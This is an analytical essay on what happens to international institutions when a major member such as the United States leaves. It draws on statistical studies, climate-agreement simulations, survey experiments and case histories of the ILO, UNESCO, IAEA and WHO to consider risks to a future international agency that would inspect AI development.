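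By this standard, 75 of the 115 institutions (65%) were resilient. Organizations did better than agreements, with 80% resilient (40 of 50) against 55% (36 of 65). These counts add up to 76 instead of 75, but this small slip barely affects the percentages. Heinkelmann-Wild argues that an organization's staff can defend it and look for new money, while a bare treaty has no staff to do this. Some of the 25-point difference may also come from using different tests for the two types. An organization counts as decaying if nobody fills the gap in its budget, while an agreement counts as decaying if fewer states ratify it or if states publicly reject its rules.

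Heinkelmann-Wild found much worse outcomes after expanding the data and changing the coding. *Die Abkehr von Hegemonialmächten aus „ihren“ Ordnungen*, Heinkelmann-Wild's 2025 German journal article, counts 166 American exits up to 2024 and gives outcomes for 130 institutions. Of these, 35% were resilient, 52% decayed and 13% failed completely. *Multilateralismus ohne Amerika?* (2025), Heinkelmann-Wild's prize essay based on the dissertation, gives similar results for 110 cases. Support held steady in 29%, while 56% decayed and 14% failed.

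The new sample has many more agreements than organizations, 101 compared with 29, but this explains little of the change. If organizations and agreements had kept their 2021 rates, the overall share of resilient institutions would have fallen only to about 61%. The rest of the drop must come from the added cases and the new coding. The 2025 article measures whether states joined or stayed, the share of their dues they paid, and the share of an agreement's signatories that ratified it within four years. These measures are more concrete than the earlier ones, which included states' public commitment to an agreement, so the later figures are probably the better guide.

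Even so, they do not show that American exits caused the decay. The article does not compare the institutions the United States left with similar ones it stayed in, some of which presumably also lost members or money over the same years. It counts any decline in one measure as decay, so a slight fall in dues and a near collapse can receive the same label. Dues and ratifications are also poor measures of effectiveness.

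The essay describes the institutions as remarkably resilient because most of them survived, although more than half had decayed. Heinkelmann-Wild (2025) likewise calls the 24 institutions that the first Trump administration challenged "largely resilient". A reader who sees only such summaries could easily conclude that little was lost.

### When the leaver is indispensable

The 2021 working paper also asks why some institutions held up better than others. Heinkelmann-Wild uses logistic regression, a method for estimating how various features change the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which here is whether the institution was resilient. The average effects are:

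- A one-unit rise on an index of institutional strength adds about 38 percentage points. The index combines features such as precise and binding rules, a large independent secretariat, monitoring and enforcement.
- A link to human rights adds about 28 points.
- Each additional major power among the members adds about 2.5 points. These are roughly the G20 states.
- American indispensability on the issue takes away about 29 points.

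The last two figures suggest that it would take about 12 more major powers, at 2.5 points each, to offset the 29 points lost with one indispensable member. This comparison is rough, because effects in a logistic model vary from case to case and do not simply add up. But it is consistent with Snidal's logic, in which other states can replace a departing member's money more easily than its relevance to the problem.

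The indispensability estimate is the most relevant number in these studies for AI, and one of the least reliable. Heinkelmann-Wild coded indispensability by judgement, after reading newspapers, think tank reports and academic work on each case. The United States counted as indispensable if these sources broadly portrayed cooperation without it as no longer beneficial, or if it actively undermined the institution from outside. This combines two problems, since a state can be essential without being hostile. The coding may also partly reflect the outcome it is supposed to explain, because commentators are more likely to say that cooperation has become pointless when an institution is visibly in trouble.

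When Heinkelmann-Wild replaced the measure with the overall size of the American economy, the effect was no longer significant. This counts in the measure's favour, since it fits the idea that a state's control over the particular issue matters most. The index of institutional strength did less well, as delegation to a secretariat, the size of the secretariat and the precision of the rules each had no significant effect when used in place of the whole index. Large secretariats may therefore help organizations survive, as Debre and Dijkstra found, without keeping them at full strength.

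The full model has ten explanatory variables and only 40 cases of decay, which is few for estimates of this kind. It also uses the 2021 coding, under which nearly twice as many institutions were resilient as in the 2025 article, and that article does not repeat the regression. A book manuscript, *After Exit*, tests a revised theory on data from 1945 to 2020 and gives more weight to whether other governments and secretariats are willing and able to lead, but it was unpublished in early 2026. Until someone repeats the analysis with the new coding, the direction of the indispensability effect is more reliable than its estimated size.

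Frontier AI could also be an extreme case of indispensability. The coding has only two values, so a state that holds a fifth of what an institution governs can receive the same score as one that holds nearly all of it. The 29 points are an average over the American exits that have occurred. None of these was from an agency created to inspect a fast-changing technology that private companies were developing mainly in one or two countries.

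### Exits that never happened

These figures cover only actual exits, and states do not leave at random. Heinkelmann-Wild finds that the United States has left 24% of the organizations that decide by majority vote, 15% of those with weighted votes and 13% of those that require unanimity. The last two percentages are based on only four and three exits respectively, but US withdrawals from agreements show a similar pattern. A veto or a weighted vote may therefore make a great power less likely to leave an AI agency, but it would also let that power block decisions while it remained a member.

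According to von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, states are also more likely to leave when their power is declining, because they expect to have even less bargaining power later. Rising states have reason to wait. A country that left an AI agency because it had pulled ahead of everyone else would be unusual, so historical averages may be a poor guide to what would follow.

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that, by some calculations, governments do not carry out about 90% of their threats to leave international institutions. Some of these threats are bluffs, but others win concessions. After President Trump threatened to leave NATO in 2018, the allies moved faster on their promise to spend 2% of national income on defence. That concession arguably strengthened NATO, but an AI agency might instead weaken its inspections to keep a great power from leaving, and a dataset of withdrawals would not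 record this.

The penalties for leaving probably deter some exits too. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas cite research by Averell Schmidt, who found that states that withdraw from treaties gain a reputation for inconsistency, and that the other members ratify fewer agreements with them in the near future. In another study they cite, states that left economic organizations were less likely to make bilateral trade agreements the following year. These findings support Keohane's argument about reputation, but Heinkelmann-Wild argues that dominant states can withstand such penalties more easily than weaker ones and have more ways to reach their goals alone. If so, the penalties would be weakest for the member whose departure would harm an AI agency most.

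## Simulations and survey experiments on the departure of a large member

The historical record rarely settles whether an exit caused an institution's decline. Researchers can also study the effects of an exit by simulating outcomes with and without it, or by running survey experiments that tell a randomly chosen group of respondents about it. They have often used American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement as the case. One simulation suggests that even a temporary absence could do lasting damage if other governments respond to it. The survey experiments suggest that the public in other countries responds little.

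### A simulated absence from the Paris Agreement

Sælen, Hovi and colleagues, in *How US withdrawal might influence cooperation under the Paris climate agreement* (2020), built an agent-based model, a computer simulation in which many separate decision-makers follow set rules and react to one another. There are 162 agents. Each is a country, except that the European Union counts as one. Every five years each agent pledges to cut its emissions by some number of percentage points, relative to their 2020 level. The decision rule, slightly simplified, is:

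pledge = starting willingness + reciprocity × (others' credible promises + others' past cuts) ÷ 2

Each agent's starting willingness comes from its country's real first pledge under the Paris Agreement. The two terms in brackets are averages that give large emitters more weight. A promise counts only to the extent that the country making it is credible. Every country starts with no credibility and earns it when reviews show that it has kept its pledges. Reciprocity runs from 0, for a country that ignores the others, to 1, for a country that matches every extra point it sees them contribute.

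Reciprocity largely determines how much an exit matters. Suppose every country would cut 2 points per period on its own, and all of them keep their promises and believe one another's records. Each country's cuts encourage the others to cut more, so pledges rise until they settle at 4 points with reciprocity at 0.5, and eventually at 20 with reciprocity at 0.9. If a country with 15% of world emissions then stops cutting for good, the others' pledges settle at about 3.5 points with reciprocity at 0.5, a loss of 13%, and at about 8.5 with reciprocity at 0.9, a loss of 57%.

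Sælen and colleagues compared a United States that stays and behaves like everyone else with one that is absent for one or two presidential terms. They did not model a permanent absence. American emissions stay flat during an absence, and the next president then rejoins immediately with the ambition of the Obama administration. The researchers did not know the true values of reciprocity, compliance or trust in the reviews, so they ran the model about a million times with different combinations of values. They counted the runs in which total emissions stayed within a budget consistent with 2°C of warming.

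| | United States stays | Absent for one term | Absent for two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| American cuts begin | 2021 | 2025 | 2031 |
| Runs within the budget, if countries may not weaken their pledges | 0.64% | 0.33% | 0.12% |
| Runs within the budget, if they may | 0.47% | 0.23% | 0.08% |
| Lowest average reciprocity in any successful run | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.5 |

The comparison between columns is more informative than the percentages themselves, which are not probabilities because nobody knows which combinations are realistic. A one-term absence roughly halves the number of successful runs, and a two-term absence cuts it by more than four-fifths. The other countries would have to raise their pledges by at least one extra percentage point in every five-year period to make up for each term of absence.

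The damage also spreads slowly to other countries. Under fairly optimistic settings, America's absence at first raises mainly its own emissions, but from about 2040 it raises other countries' emissions by more. Under middling settings, its absence makes hardly any difference because the agreement fails anyway.

An exit therefore does most harm to an agreement that was working well. This can be reconciled with Heinkelmann-Wild's apparently conflicting finding that institutions with strong rules and monitoring are more resilient. In the worked example, the group with high reciprocity loses more than half its pledges and still cuts over twice as much as the other group did before anyone left. An AI agency whose members trusted its inspections could lose a lot when one of them left and still do more than a weak agency with all its members.

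Sælen and colleagues excluded negative reciprocity from their model, so an American absence can only lower other countries' pledges or leave them unchanged. The model therefore cannot show that other governments would respond by doing less. Many economic models of climate policy assume the opposite, that a country does less when others do more, and in those models an exit would lead the remaining members to increase their efforts. Sælen and colleagues call their assumption optimistic because it allows one country's ambition to raise another's, but it is the more pessimistic assumption about the effects of an exit. They defend it with laboratory evidence that individuals tend to contribute more when others do, though governments may behave differently.

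The model also cannot show whether one exit causes others, because its agents can change their pledges but cannot leave. It simulates something closer to inaction than to withdrawal, since a United States that stayed in the agreement but cut no emissions for the same number of years would produce the same results. A reluctant member has no way to obstruct the others in the model, so the model cannot test an argument Sælen and colleagues attribute to Kemp (2017), that a reluctant United States might do less harm outside the agreement than inside it.

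An earlier simulation, *The effectiveness of climate clubs under Donald Trump*, examined smaller groups of countries that agree to cut emissions together. The United States could lead a club, join an existing one if that suited it, or stay out regardless. Sælen and colleagues found that the lack of American leadership held the clubs back significantly, but that it mattered less whether the United States was willing to join later. If the same holds for AI, a great power's refusal to help found an agency would do more harm than its later refusal to join.

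### How the public in other countries responds

Governments might reciprocate because their voters insist on it. If people resent paying to solve a problem a large country has stopped working on, its exit will make cooperation harder to defend in other countries. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer tested this in *Commitment-Failures Are Unlikely to Undermine Public Support for the Paris Agreement* (2019), with 3,000 participants in China and 3,007 in the United States. Each participant chose five times between two imaginary climate agreements that differed at random in cost to households, legal force, membership and other features. The researchers also gave most participants information about their own country's coal use, either alone or compared with that of the other surveyed country, Britain, or other countries in general, while a control group received none.

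Bad news about other countries did not turn people against the agreements. Among participants who learned that Britain was burning more coal, for example, the probability of supporting the most popular agreement fell by 12 percentage points but stayed above 75%. The paper treats this as a minor effect, although a fall of that size could decide a close vote. Chinese participants hardly reacted to other countries' behaviour. Americans who heard that China's coal use had risen became keener to include China in the agreement.

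However, the countries in this experiment only failed to cut their coal use, and none of them left an agreement. Differences in membership are closer to an exit, and in both countries surveyed, agreements that included fewer of the large emitters had less support. A large member's departure may therefore reduce public support more than its broken promises would. Participants also had to pick one of two agreements, so the experiment did not measure how many would have preferred no agreement.

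*When Trump withdraws from global agreements, will the public follow?* (Good Authority, 2026) describes a survey experiment in Argentina by the political scientists Sabrina Arias and Lotem Bassan-Nygate. They showed randomly chosen groups either news of the American exit from the Paris Agreement, information about a possible Argentine exit, or only background on the agreement. News of the American exit slightly weakened concern about the climate but did not meaningfully change support for the agreement or for other international institutions. Information that Argentina itself might leave did reduce support for the agreement.

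Arias and Bassan-Nygate conclude that a cascade of withdrawals is unlikely, but a survey of one country's public is not enough to support that conclusion. Their article gives no sample size, so it is hard to judge how large an effect the survey could have missed. A government can also follow another country out without waiting for its voters. Argentina's president, Javier Milei, has said he is considering leaving the agreement, according to the European Center for Populism Studies (2026).

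People may care less about the exit itself than about how it turns out for the leaver. *The Brexit deterrent?* (2021) reports an experiment in all the remaining EU member states after Britain voted to leave. Information about the economic harm to Britain had no significant effect on participants, but positive information about Britain's regained sovereignty made them significantly more optimistic about their own country leaving the EU. This is a problem for an institution that relies on a leaver's misfortunes to keep other members in. It also suggests that an AI agency would be in more danger if the state that left was visibly doing well a few years later.

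### What moves the leaver's own voters

A great power's voters might also stop it from leaving. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024), in *Public support for withdrawal from international organizations*, ran four experiments in the United States. Just before the 2020 election, they asked people whether the country should leave or remain in international organizations that sometimes fall short, and 65% preferred to remain. In two of the experiments, 1,824 people chose between pairs of imaginary presidential candidates whose policies and backgrounds varied at random. A promise to withdraw from an imperfect organization raised a candidate's support by about 5 percentage points among Republicans but lowered it by 6 to 10 points among Democrats and 4 or 5 among independents. A Republican president could therefore gain support from the party's own voters by leaving, even though most Americans would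 rather stay.

The other two experiments tested whether the stated reason for leaving matters. In 2018, participants read about an economic organization that had disappointed the United States. Some also read a sentence in which analysts said the organization had reduced national security, worsened the effects of globalization or cost too much. Among the 479 attentive participants, this sentence raised support for withdrawal from 12% to 25%. Which complaint they read made no clear difference.

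In the 2020 version, 1,854 attentive participants read about a candidate who boasted of having left NATO, the World Trade Organization and the World Meteorological Organization. Adding that these bodies did not advance American interests raised approval of the candidate's policies by 0.14 points on a four-point scale. Adding only that their headquarters needed to move raised it by 0.10 points, and the difference was not statistically significant. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas stress the appeal to national interests, but on this measure the headquarters reason worked almost as well, so a leader who wants to leave may not need a strong reason. Tone could matter too. Brutger, Clark and Zvobgo, in *Angry Rhetoric*, found that belligerent language about disengagement from the World Trade Organization lowers support for it regardless of the substance.

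Voters also take cues from the decision to withdraw. In January 2025, before President Trump's second inauguration, Arias and Bassan-Nygate told some Americans that experts expected the country to leave the Paris Agreement. These participants supported the agreement less than those who read that the country would probably stay or that the outcome was uncertain, and the difference was most noticeable among Republicans. After the withdrawal was official, Republican support was 9.3 points lower than before. This drop is weaker evidence than the experiment because other events in those weeks could also have affected support. Tingley (2019), in *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion*, found that joining had the opposite effect, with Americans much more supportive of policies to control emissions in scenarios where their government had joined the Paris Agreement. Withdrawal may therefore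 make a later return harder by weakening support for the policies that membership requires.

An institution's design can also affect whether voters want their country to leave. In *Why EU member states should take heed of the sovereignty concerns*, Yordanova, Angelova and colleagues (2020) asked Germans to consider an imaginary referendum on leaving the EU. Reminding them that other members could outvote Germany significantly raised support for leaving, while other arguments had little effect. Heinkelmann-Wild's figures are consistent with this, since the United States has left a larger share of the organizations that decide by majority vote than of those that don't. An AI agency that could overrule a great power would give its opponents in that country an effective argument for leaving.

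### Why an AI race could differ

Survey experiments on climate policy may overstate how patient people would be with a country that leaves an agreement during a technological race. Beiser-McGrath and Bernauer acknowledge that burning less coal also improves the air at home, which gives people a reason to support cuts whatever other countries do. A government that limits the training of powerful AI models also benefits at home, because it reduces the risk of an accident there. But if a rival leaves the agency and trains without limits, that government may fall behind militarily and economically. It then has a strong reason to drop its own limits, even if it would have preferred to keep them.

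The pressure would vary greatly between states. A state with its own frontier models might respond almost in full, with a reciprocity close to 1. Most states have no such models and could not join a race even if they wanted to, so they would have little reason to leave. They might value the agency more with a dangerous state outside it. An exit could therefore prompt few others and still defeat the agency's main purpose, if the one or two remaining members with frontier models resumed unrestricted training.

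A withdrawal from an AI agency could also affect other members much faster than in the simulation. In the simulation, a pledge covers the period from six to ten years after a country submits it, which is partly why an American absence takes so long to affect other countries' emissions. A new president has time to rejoin before most of the damage is done. A developer can train a new AI model in months, so a four-year absence from an AI agency would span several generations of models.

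Survey participants also poorly represent the people who would decide how to respond to an exit. A few officials, relying partly on secret intelligence, would judge whether a rival's laboratories had become a threat. Their reaction could be much stronger or weaker than the public's. Public opinion would probably matter more in the leaving state, where a president has to justify the decision to leave, than in the states deciding how to respond.

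Laboratory games could come closer to the incentives of a race. Martin, Timmons and Lunn, in *How Well do Economic Games Model Collective Climate Action?*, reviewed 165 sources on games that measure cooperation under controlled conditions. In a threshold game, players benefit only if their combined contributions reach a target, much like the ten states that had to cover the cost of an institution. A researcher could give one player half the money, remove that player from some groups midway, and see whether the others still reached the target. In a second version, the departure would also shrink the reward, and in a third, the player who left could win a prize for finishing ahead of the rest. Comparing the three versions would separate the effects of lost money, lost relevance and pressure to race, although the players would still be individuals risking small sums.

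## Case history: the United States in the ILO, UNESCO and the IAEA

Governments often leave an institution to change it. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas see withdrawal mainly as a bargaining tool that states use after votes, money and diplomacy inside the organization have failed. The United States has used withdrawal this way against the International Labour Organization (ILO), which sets labour standards, UNESCO, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. If leaving reliably brought reform, a major power would have good reason to try it with an AI agency.

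| Episode | Notice | Exit | Return | American dues at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ILO | November 1975 (Ford) | November 1977 (Carter) | February 1980 (Carter) | 25% of the budget |
| IAEA | None | September 1982 (Reagan), participation only | February 1983 (Reagan) | Payments suspended |
| UNESCO, first exit | December 1983 (Reagan) | December 1984 (Reagan) | 2003 (George W. Bush) | 25% of members' dues |
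| UNESCO, second exit | October 2017 (Trump) | December 2018 (Trump) | 2023 (Biden) | 22%, unpaid since 2011 |
| UNESCO, third exit | July 2025 (Trump) | Due 31 December 2026 | | 22% |

These episodes are a small and unusual part of the 115 American exits in Heinkelmann-Wild's 2021 data. The United States said what it wanted and, unlike at UNIDO, returned after every exit before the latest one from UNESCO. The episodes therefore probably make leaving look more effective than it usually is. They are good evidence about the order of events, such as whether a reform came before the exit or only after the agency changed its leader, but they cannot show what would have happened if the United States had stayed.

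### The ILO, 1975 to 1980

Each ILO member sends employers and trade unionists as well as officials to the annual conference, and all of them vote independently. In 1974 the conference condemned Israel for racial discrimination and violations of union rights, although no expert body had examined the charges. A year later it admitted the Palestine Liberation Organization as an observer. Secretary of State Henry Kissinger gave two years' notice that November. Beigbeder (1979), in *The United States' Withdrawal from the International Labor Organization*, lists Kissinger's four complaints:

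- Many governments controlled the delegates who were supposed to speak for workers and employers.
- The conference condemned human rights abuses in some countries and overlooked them in others.
- It condemned states without following its own fact-finding procedures.
- It spent too much time on political disputes that belonged elsewhere in the UN.

Kissinger added in his letter that the United States did not want to leave and did not expect to. Carter (1977) quoted this passage in *International Labor Organization Statement by the President*, five months before the deadline. But two years of warning achieved little. In June 1977, a proposal to screen out political resolutions failed despite a vote of 134 to 2, because 219 delegates abstained and the vote lacked a quorum. The United States left in November.

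The US withdrawal cost the ILO $42.3 million, a quarter of its $169 million budget for 1978 and 1979. The organization cut $36.6 million and asked the other members for the remaining $5.7 million. Thirty of them gave about $6.7 million, roughly a sixth of the lost US funding. The ILO abolished 110 of its roughly 2,600 posts, discontinued a well-regarded series on labour legislation, postponed meetings and reduced its regional services. The loss was serious but similar to other financial shocks, such as a fall in the dollar that opened another $22.5 million gap in the same budget.

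In June 1978 a new resolution against Israel failed for lack of a quorum, as the American-backed proposal had the year before. Beigbeder thinks the exit played a part, but adds that many members had grown tired of such disputes and that the ILO had not changed its constitution. Carter (1980), in *International Labor Organization Statement on the U.S. Decision To Rejoin the Organization*, gave the members more credit, saying they had taken steps to make worker and employer delegates more independent, investigated abuses in several countries, including the Soviet Union, and strengthened due process. The United States went back to paying a quarter of the budget, according to *Sustaining Improved U.S. Participation in the International Labor Organization Requires New Approaches* (1984), a report by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress.

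Of the full exits, the one from the ILO best supports the claim that leaving brings reform. Carter took the United States out and brought it back 27 months later, so a change of government cannot explain the return. But he had an obvious interest in presenting the exit as a success. Domestic politics may also explain why the country left, since it stayed in the WHO and UNESCO at the time even though both had also condemned Israel.

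In Beigbeder's account, the ILO stood out because the main American union federation, the AFL-CIO, and the US Chamber of Commerce were hostile to it. Carter needed political support for an energy bill and the Panama Canal treaties, and overruled the secretary of state and the national security adviser, who wanted to give the ILO another year. The AFL-CIO supported the return in 1980, three months after its president, George Meany, the ILO's fiercest American critic, retired. The ILO may therefore have had to satisfy a few powerful groups in Washington more than the government as a whole.

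### UNESCO after the first exit

The Reagan administration accused UNESCO of political bias, bad management and uncontrolled spending. One official, quoted in Time's *Waving Goodbye to UNESCO*, complained that it had "extraneously politicized virtually every subject it deals with". A GAO review completed shortly before the US left supported the complaint about management. It found that the member states hardly supervised the secretariat and that the director-general, Amadou-Mahtar M'Bow, made most of the important decisions and many routine ones.

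*UNESCO Pullout Intent Is Reform*, a newspaper report from the end of 1984, describes general agreement that the year's notice had made the organization take reform seriously. In a letter that appears in *The United States Withdrawal from UNESCO*, Secretary of State George Shultz told M'Bow that the changes were not enough, but that sufficient reform could bring the United States back.

When the United States left, UNESCO lost a quarter of a two-year budget that Time put at $374 million. Britain and Singapore left a year later. In March 1985 twelve of the main remaining contributors warned that UNESCO might not survive unless it cut spending soon, and NZPA-Reuter reported that they were demanding details of its programmes to look for cuts. The American exit had strengthened the case for cuts made by members who could still vote on the budget.

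GAO's *UNESCO* (1992) calculates that, in real terms, the regular budget, which members' dues pay for, grew by 7.9% a year in 1984–85 and shrank by 14.3% a year in 1986–87. The total fall over those last two years, about 27%, was close to the share that the departing members had paid, so the remaining members paid little more than before. The United States got the smaller budget it had wanted, but largely because it had stopped contributing. Real growth resumed in 1990–91, at about 2% a year.

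Management took longer to improve. GAO found very little reform before November 1987, when M'Bow's second term was ending and the members elected a new director-general. UNESCO then reduced its separate activities from 2,041 to 1,354, let directors make decisions for their own units and began to appraise staff on their actual work. But about 73% of the staff still worked at the Paris headquarters, almost the same proportion as in 1984, and UNESCO had evaluated the impact of only 8% of its activities. The US exit may have helped bring about the change of leader, but M'Bow's term would have expired in 1987 anyway.

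Reform also does not explain why the United States returned when it did. In 1990 the State Department judged UNESCO's changes insufficient. By March 1993 UNESCO had acted on eight of GAO's twelve recommendations, according to GAO's *UNESCO* (1993), yet the United States waited until 2002 to announce that it would rejoin. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas accept that the reforms mattered, but also link the decision to the Bush administration's search for support for the Iraq war and the war on terror.

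While outside UNESCO, the United States kept some of what it valued. It had an observer mission in Paris and gave UNESCO about $4 million in 1990–91, mainly for science, compared with dues of about $47 million a year before it left. A state that can buy the parts of an institution it likes has less reason to rejoin. An AI agency that sold its safety research to former members, for example, would make leaving more attractive.

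### Why the IAEA suspension was short

The IAEA dispute began on the last afternoon of the agency's annual conference in September 1982. Iraq, whose reactor Israel had bombed the year before, proposed rejecting the credentials of Israel's delegates. The American delegate replied that this would amount to suspending a member, which required a two-thirds majority, and that the United States would leave the conference and reconsider its role in the agency. IAEA's *Record of the Two Hundred and Forty-Sixth Plenary Meeting* (1983) shows a 40-40 tie, so the proposal had failed. Madagascar's delegate then asked to have a late vote counted, the conference's president agreed, and the proposal passed by 41 to 40. The American, British and Italian delegations walked out, and Washington suspended its payments.

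The vote changed almost nothing. The Christian Science Monitor's *US tries to get back into UN's anti-A-bomb agency* notes that the conference had only an hour left and that Israel remained a member of the agency. But American officials feared the vote was the start of a campaign to expel Israel from the whole UN system.

The United States returned to the IAEA after five months, mainly because it needed the agency. The State Department's draft *Interagency Group Meeting on IAEA Reassessment* (1983) records that officials from several departments finished a three-month review in January 1983. They agreed unanimously that the agency's inspections were critical to American security and that nothing could replace them in the near term. By contrast, a 2026 opinion article, RealClearWorld's *The U.S. Drops the Ball at the ILO*, calls the ILO useful to the United States but not vital, and suggests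 that this is why Carter was willing to leave it.

Returning to the IAEA was also easy, because the United States had never formally ended its membership and did not have to rejoin. Congress had made $10 million of funding conditional on the IAEA's board certifying that Israel could participate fully, which it already could. The remaining problem was finding a form of certificate that would satisfy the senator who had written the condition.

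The agency needed the United States too. Its head, Hans Blix, told the UN General Assembly that American participation was "vitally important" (United Nations, *71st Plenary Meeting*, 1982). By February the United States owed $14.5 million. The agency could operate without that money until November, but American national laboratories did key research on inspection methods, and a congressional source warned that they would move those teams to other work without new funding by 1 April. That would set the research back by at least six months.

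At the next conference, in October 1983, Iran proposed rejecting Israel's credentials again, and the American delegate repeated the threat to suspend participation. This time the Nordic countries moved that the conference take no action. The motion passed by 52 votes to 24, with 7 abstentions (IAEA, *Record of the Two Hundred and Fifty-Sixth Plenary Meeting*, 1984). Nigeria, which had voted against Israel in 1982, supported it.

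The American threat probably helped, but the circumstances of the two votes also differed. The 1982 vote came days after a massacre of Palestinians in Beirut refugee camps, and many delegates wanted to punish Israel for not preventing it. The second vote was on a procedural motion, which let governments avoid a decision without defending Israel. Nigeria and Egypt said they had supported the motion only on procedural grounds.

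The IAEA is the closest of the three to an agency that would inspect AI data centres. Its history suggests that a great power will hesitate to leave an agency whose inspectors tell it what its rivals are doing. The leading state in AI would have less reason to stay if it thought its intelligence services could monitor foreign laboratories well enough on their own, or if it was so far ahead that it saw no rival worth inspecting.

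### What leaving and threatening to leave achieved

The American government argued that other members would take its complaints seriously only if it was prepared to leave. At a November 1982 meeting, recorded in the State Department's *IG on IAEA Reassessment* (1982), officials noted that foreign governments were beginning to understand that the review was serious. The ILO and the IAEA each rejected a move against Israel within about a year of the American departure.

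Critics replied that a state cannot vote in an organization it has left. When the United States left UNESCO, Congressman Jim Leach asked how an empty chair could protect American views any better. Beigbeder used the same image about the ILO, and doubted that leaving the ILO or withholding money from UNESCO had reformed either organization. One IAEA staff member told The Christian Science Monitor that a protest against politics in the agency had led to "more politicking, much more". A critic in Washington expected that developing countries would now say the United States cared more about Israel than about stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

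Both sides have some evidence, because the results depended on what the United States demanded. It did best with narrow demands that other members could meet in a single vote. In 1974 it began withholding its UNESCO dues after the organization excluded Israel from its European group. UNESCO admitted Israel to the group in November 1976, and the United States resumed paying without ever having threatened to leave. The IAEA credentials dispute was just as narrow. So was the American demand for lower postal costs in 2018, and the United States only had to threaten to leave the Universal Postal Union to win it.

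Broad demands fared worse. The ILO could not guarantee independent workers' delegates without excluding the many members whose governments did not allow independent unions, as an inquiry had already concluded in 1954. UNESCO needed a new leader and several more years before its management improved. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas likewise find that withdrawal alone rarely leads to deep reform.

This is a problem for an AI agency, because narrow concessions could do it the most harm. Cancelling one inspection, exempting one military data centre or replacing one inspector would each seem less damaging than losing the agency's strongest member. By contrast, in 1983 the United States asked IAEA members only to leave Israel's delegation alone, which did not weaken any inspection.

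A state can also apply pressure without leaving, by not paying its dues. The United States is still a member of the ILO and its largest contributor, and is supposed to pay 22% of the budget. On 29 May 2026 it owed 257 million Swiss francs ($328 million), including arrears from the two previous years, according to the Reuters journalists Le Poidevin and Farge. The ILO was facing job cuts at the time.

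### How UNESCO spread its funding

UNESCO faced the same problem in 2011, when it admitted Palestine as a member. American law barred funding for any UN agency that did so, and the Obama administration stopped paying dues that made up 22% of the regular budget. Ten years later, Heinkelmann-Wild still counted UNESCO among the institutions in severe financial crisis. UNESCO lost no further money when the United States formally left in 2018, because the country had paid no dues for seven years.

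The US return to UNESCO in 2023 is weak evidence that its exit worked. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas report that the Biden administration saw improvements in UNESCO's management and finances, but also wanted to stop China from gaining influence over global standards while the United States was absent. Palestine was still a member, and the United States had changed its own position. A new president wanted to rejoin, Congress waived the ban on funding, and the government promised to pay off more than $600 million in arrears over several years.

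By then UNESCO depended much less on American money. In July 2025 its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, put the American contribution at 8% of the total budget and said that voluntary contributions had doubled since 2018. The 8% is a share of all UNESCO's income, including voluntary contributions, so it can't be compared directly with the 25% of 1984 or the 22% of 2011, which are shares of members' dues. The United States still owed 22% of those dues in 2025.

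UNESCO became less dependent on American money mainly by raising more from other sources, without reducing the American share of the dues. In 2025 the United States paid 22% of the dues, which came to 8% of UNESCO's total income, so dues must have supplied only about 36% of the total. In 1992–93, by GAO's figures, dues supplied $445 million out of $720 million, or 62%. A member paying 22% of the dues would then have provided nearly 14% of UNESCO's income.

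Another method is to limit how much any one member pays. After the first American exit, the largest contributor was Japan, at 16% of the regular budget in 1990–91, so no single departure could again have cost UNESCO a quarter of its dues. But a cap raises everyone else's dues, and UNESCO's largest share rose again to 22% after the United States returned.

Relying on voluntary contributions is less risky for an organization that restores monuments and runs literacy projects than for one that inspects its donors. An AI agency could rely on them for training and research, but it would be safer to fund its inspectors from members' dues. It would also be safer to limit the share of dues any one member pays and to keep a reserve that could replace the largest member's dues for a year or two.

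The third exit gives the United States less leverage than the first did. It threatens a much smaller part of UNESCO's income, and the other members may prefer to wait for the next president, since the United States has come back twice and about half of all states that leave return. The demands are also hard to meet. *Here We Go Again* (Cottiero and Haggard, 2025) lists the official reasons for leaving, which include Palestine's membership, "divisive social and cultural causes" and too much attention to the UN's Sustainable Development Goals. UNESCO had already kept Palestine as a member after the United States stopped its funding and then withdrew. The United States could still press other governments directly, through trade or aid, but it can do that whether or not it belongs to UNESCO.

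## Case history: the World Health Organization without the Soviet bloc and without the United States

The World Health Organization (WHO) has at different times lost both Cold War superpowers. The Soviet Union and its allies walked out in 1949 and 1950 and began to return in the mid-1950s. The United States declared its exit complete in January 2026. The Soviet exit cost the WHO little money, but the American exit took away its largest donor. In both cases, the other members avoided saying that a country had left.

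### Why the Soviet bloc walked out

In February 1949 the Soviet Union, Ukraine and Byelorussia, which held separate seats, resigned from the WHO by telegram. They complained that it was doing too little to control disease and spread medical knowledge, according to a contemporary newspaper report, *SOVIET WALKS OUT OF THE WORLD HEALTH ORGANISATION OF THE UNITED NATIONS*. The director-general, Brock Chisholm, refused to accept the resignations and said it was too early to criticize an organization that had been at work for only a few months. Other communist governments followed. The WHO counts seven states that gave notice in 1949 and 1950, while the history *Technology transfer, intellectual property, and the fight for the soul of WHO* counts eight by August 1950.

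That history traces much of the anger to penicillin. Eastern European governments wanted to produce it themselves, but the WHO could not buy them the extraction machines they needed. Poland blamed the United States for this and the WHO for not challenging the United States. *The Establishment of the World Health Organization* (2017) warns against assuming that Hungary and others simply followed Moscow, since they had substantial complaints of their own. This fits von Borzyskowski and Vabulas's warning that a cluster of exits may reflect a shared grievance.

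An AI agency could face the same grievance. If members joined hoping to get advanced chips or models, and the leading states refused to share them, the agency might lose many of its weaker members while the strongest one stayed.

### A membership that could not end

The WHO's constitution has no general exit clause. Steven Solomon, the WHO's legal officer, says its drafters left one out in 1946 because they thought a universal organization would make the world safer from disease (quoted in Cullinan, 2026, *Member States to Discuss US Withdrawal from WHO*). The World Health Assembly, in which all members vote, therefore had no procedure for the Soviet bloc's notices of withdrawal. In 1950 it resolved that it would always welcome the absent states' cooperation and that no further action was desirable for the time being. The WHO then treated these states as inactive members.

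It also kept billing them. By July 1955, when the Soviet government announced its return, its arrears had reached an estimated $3.7 million, according to another newspaper report, *WORLD HEALTH ORGANISATION*. The 1956 assembly agreed that returning states would pay their dues in full for the years in which they had taken part, but only 5% for the other years, according to *World Health Organization* (2009), the online edition of a contemporary summary. If the whole $3.7 million had come from years of absence, the Soviet Union would have owed $185,000.

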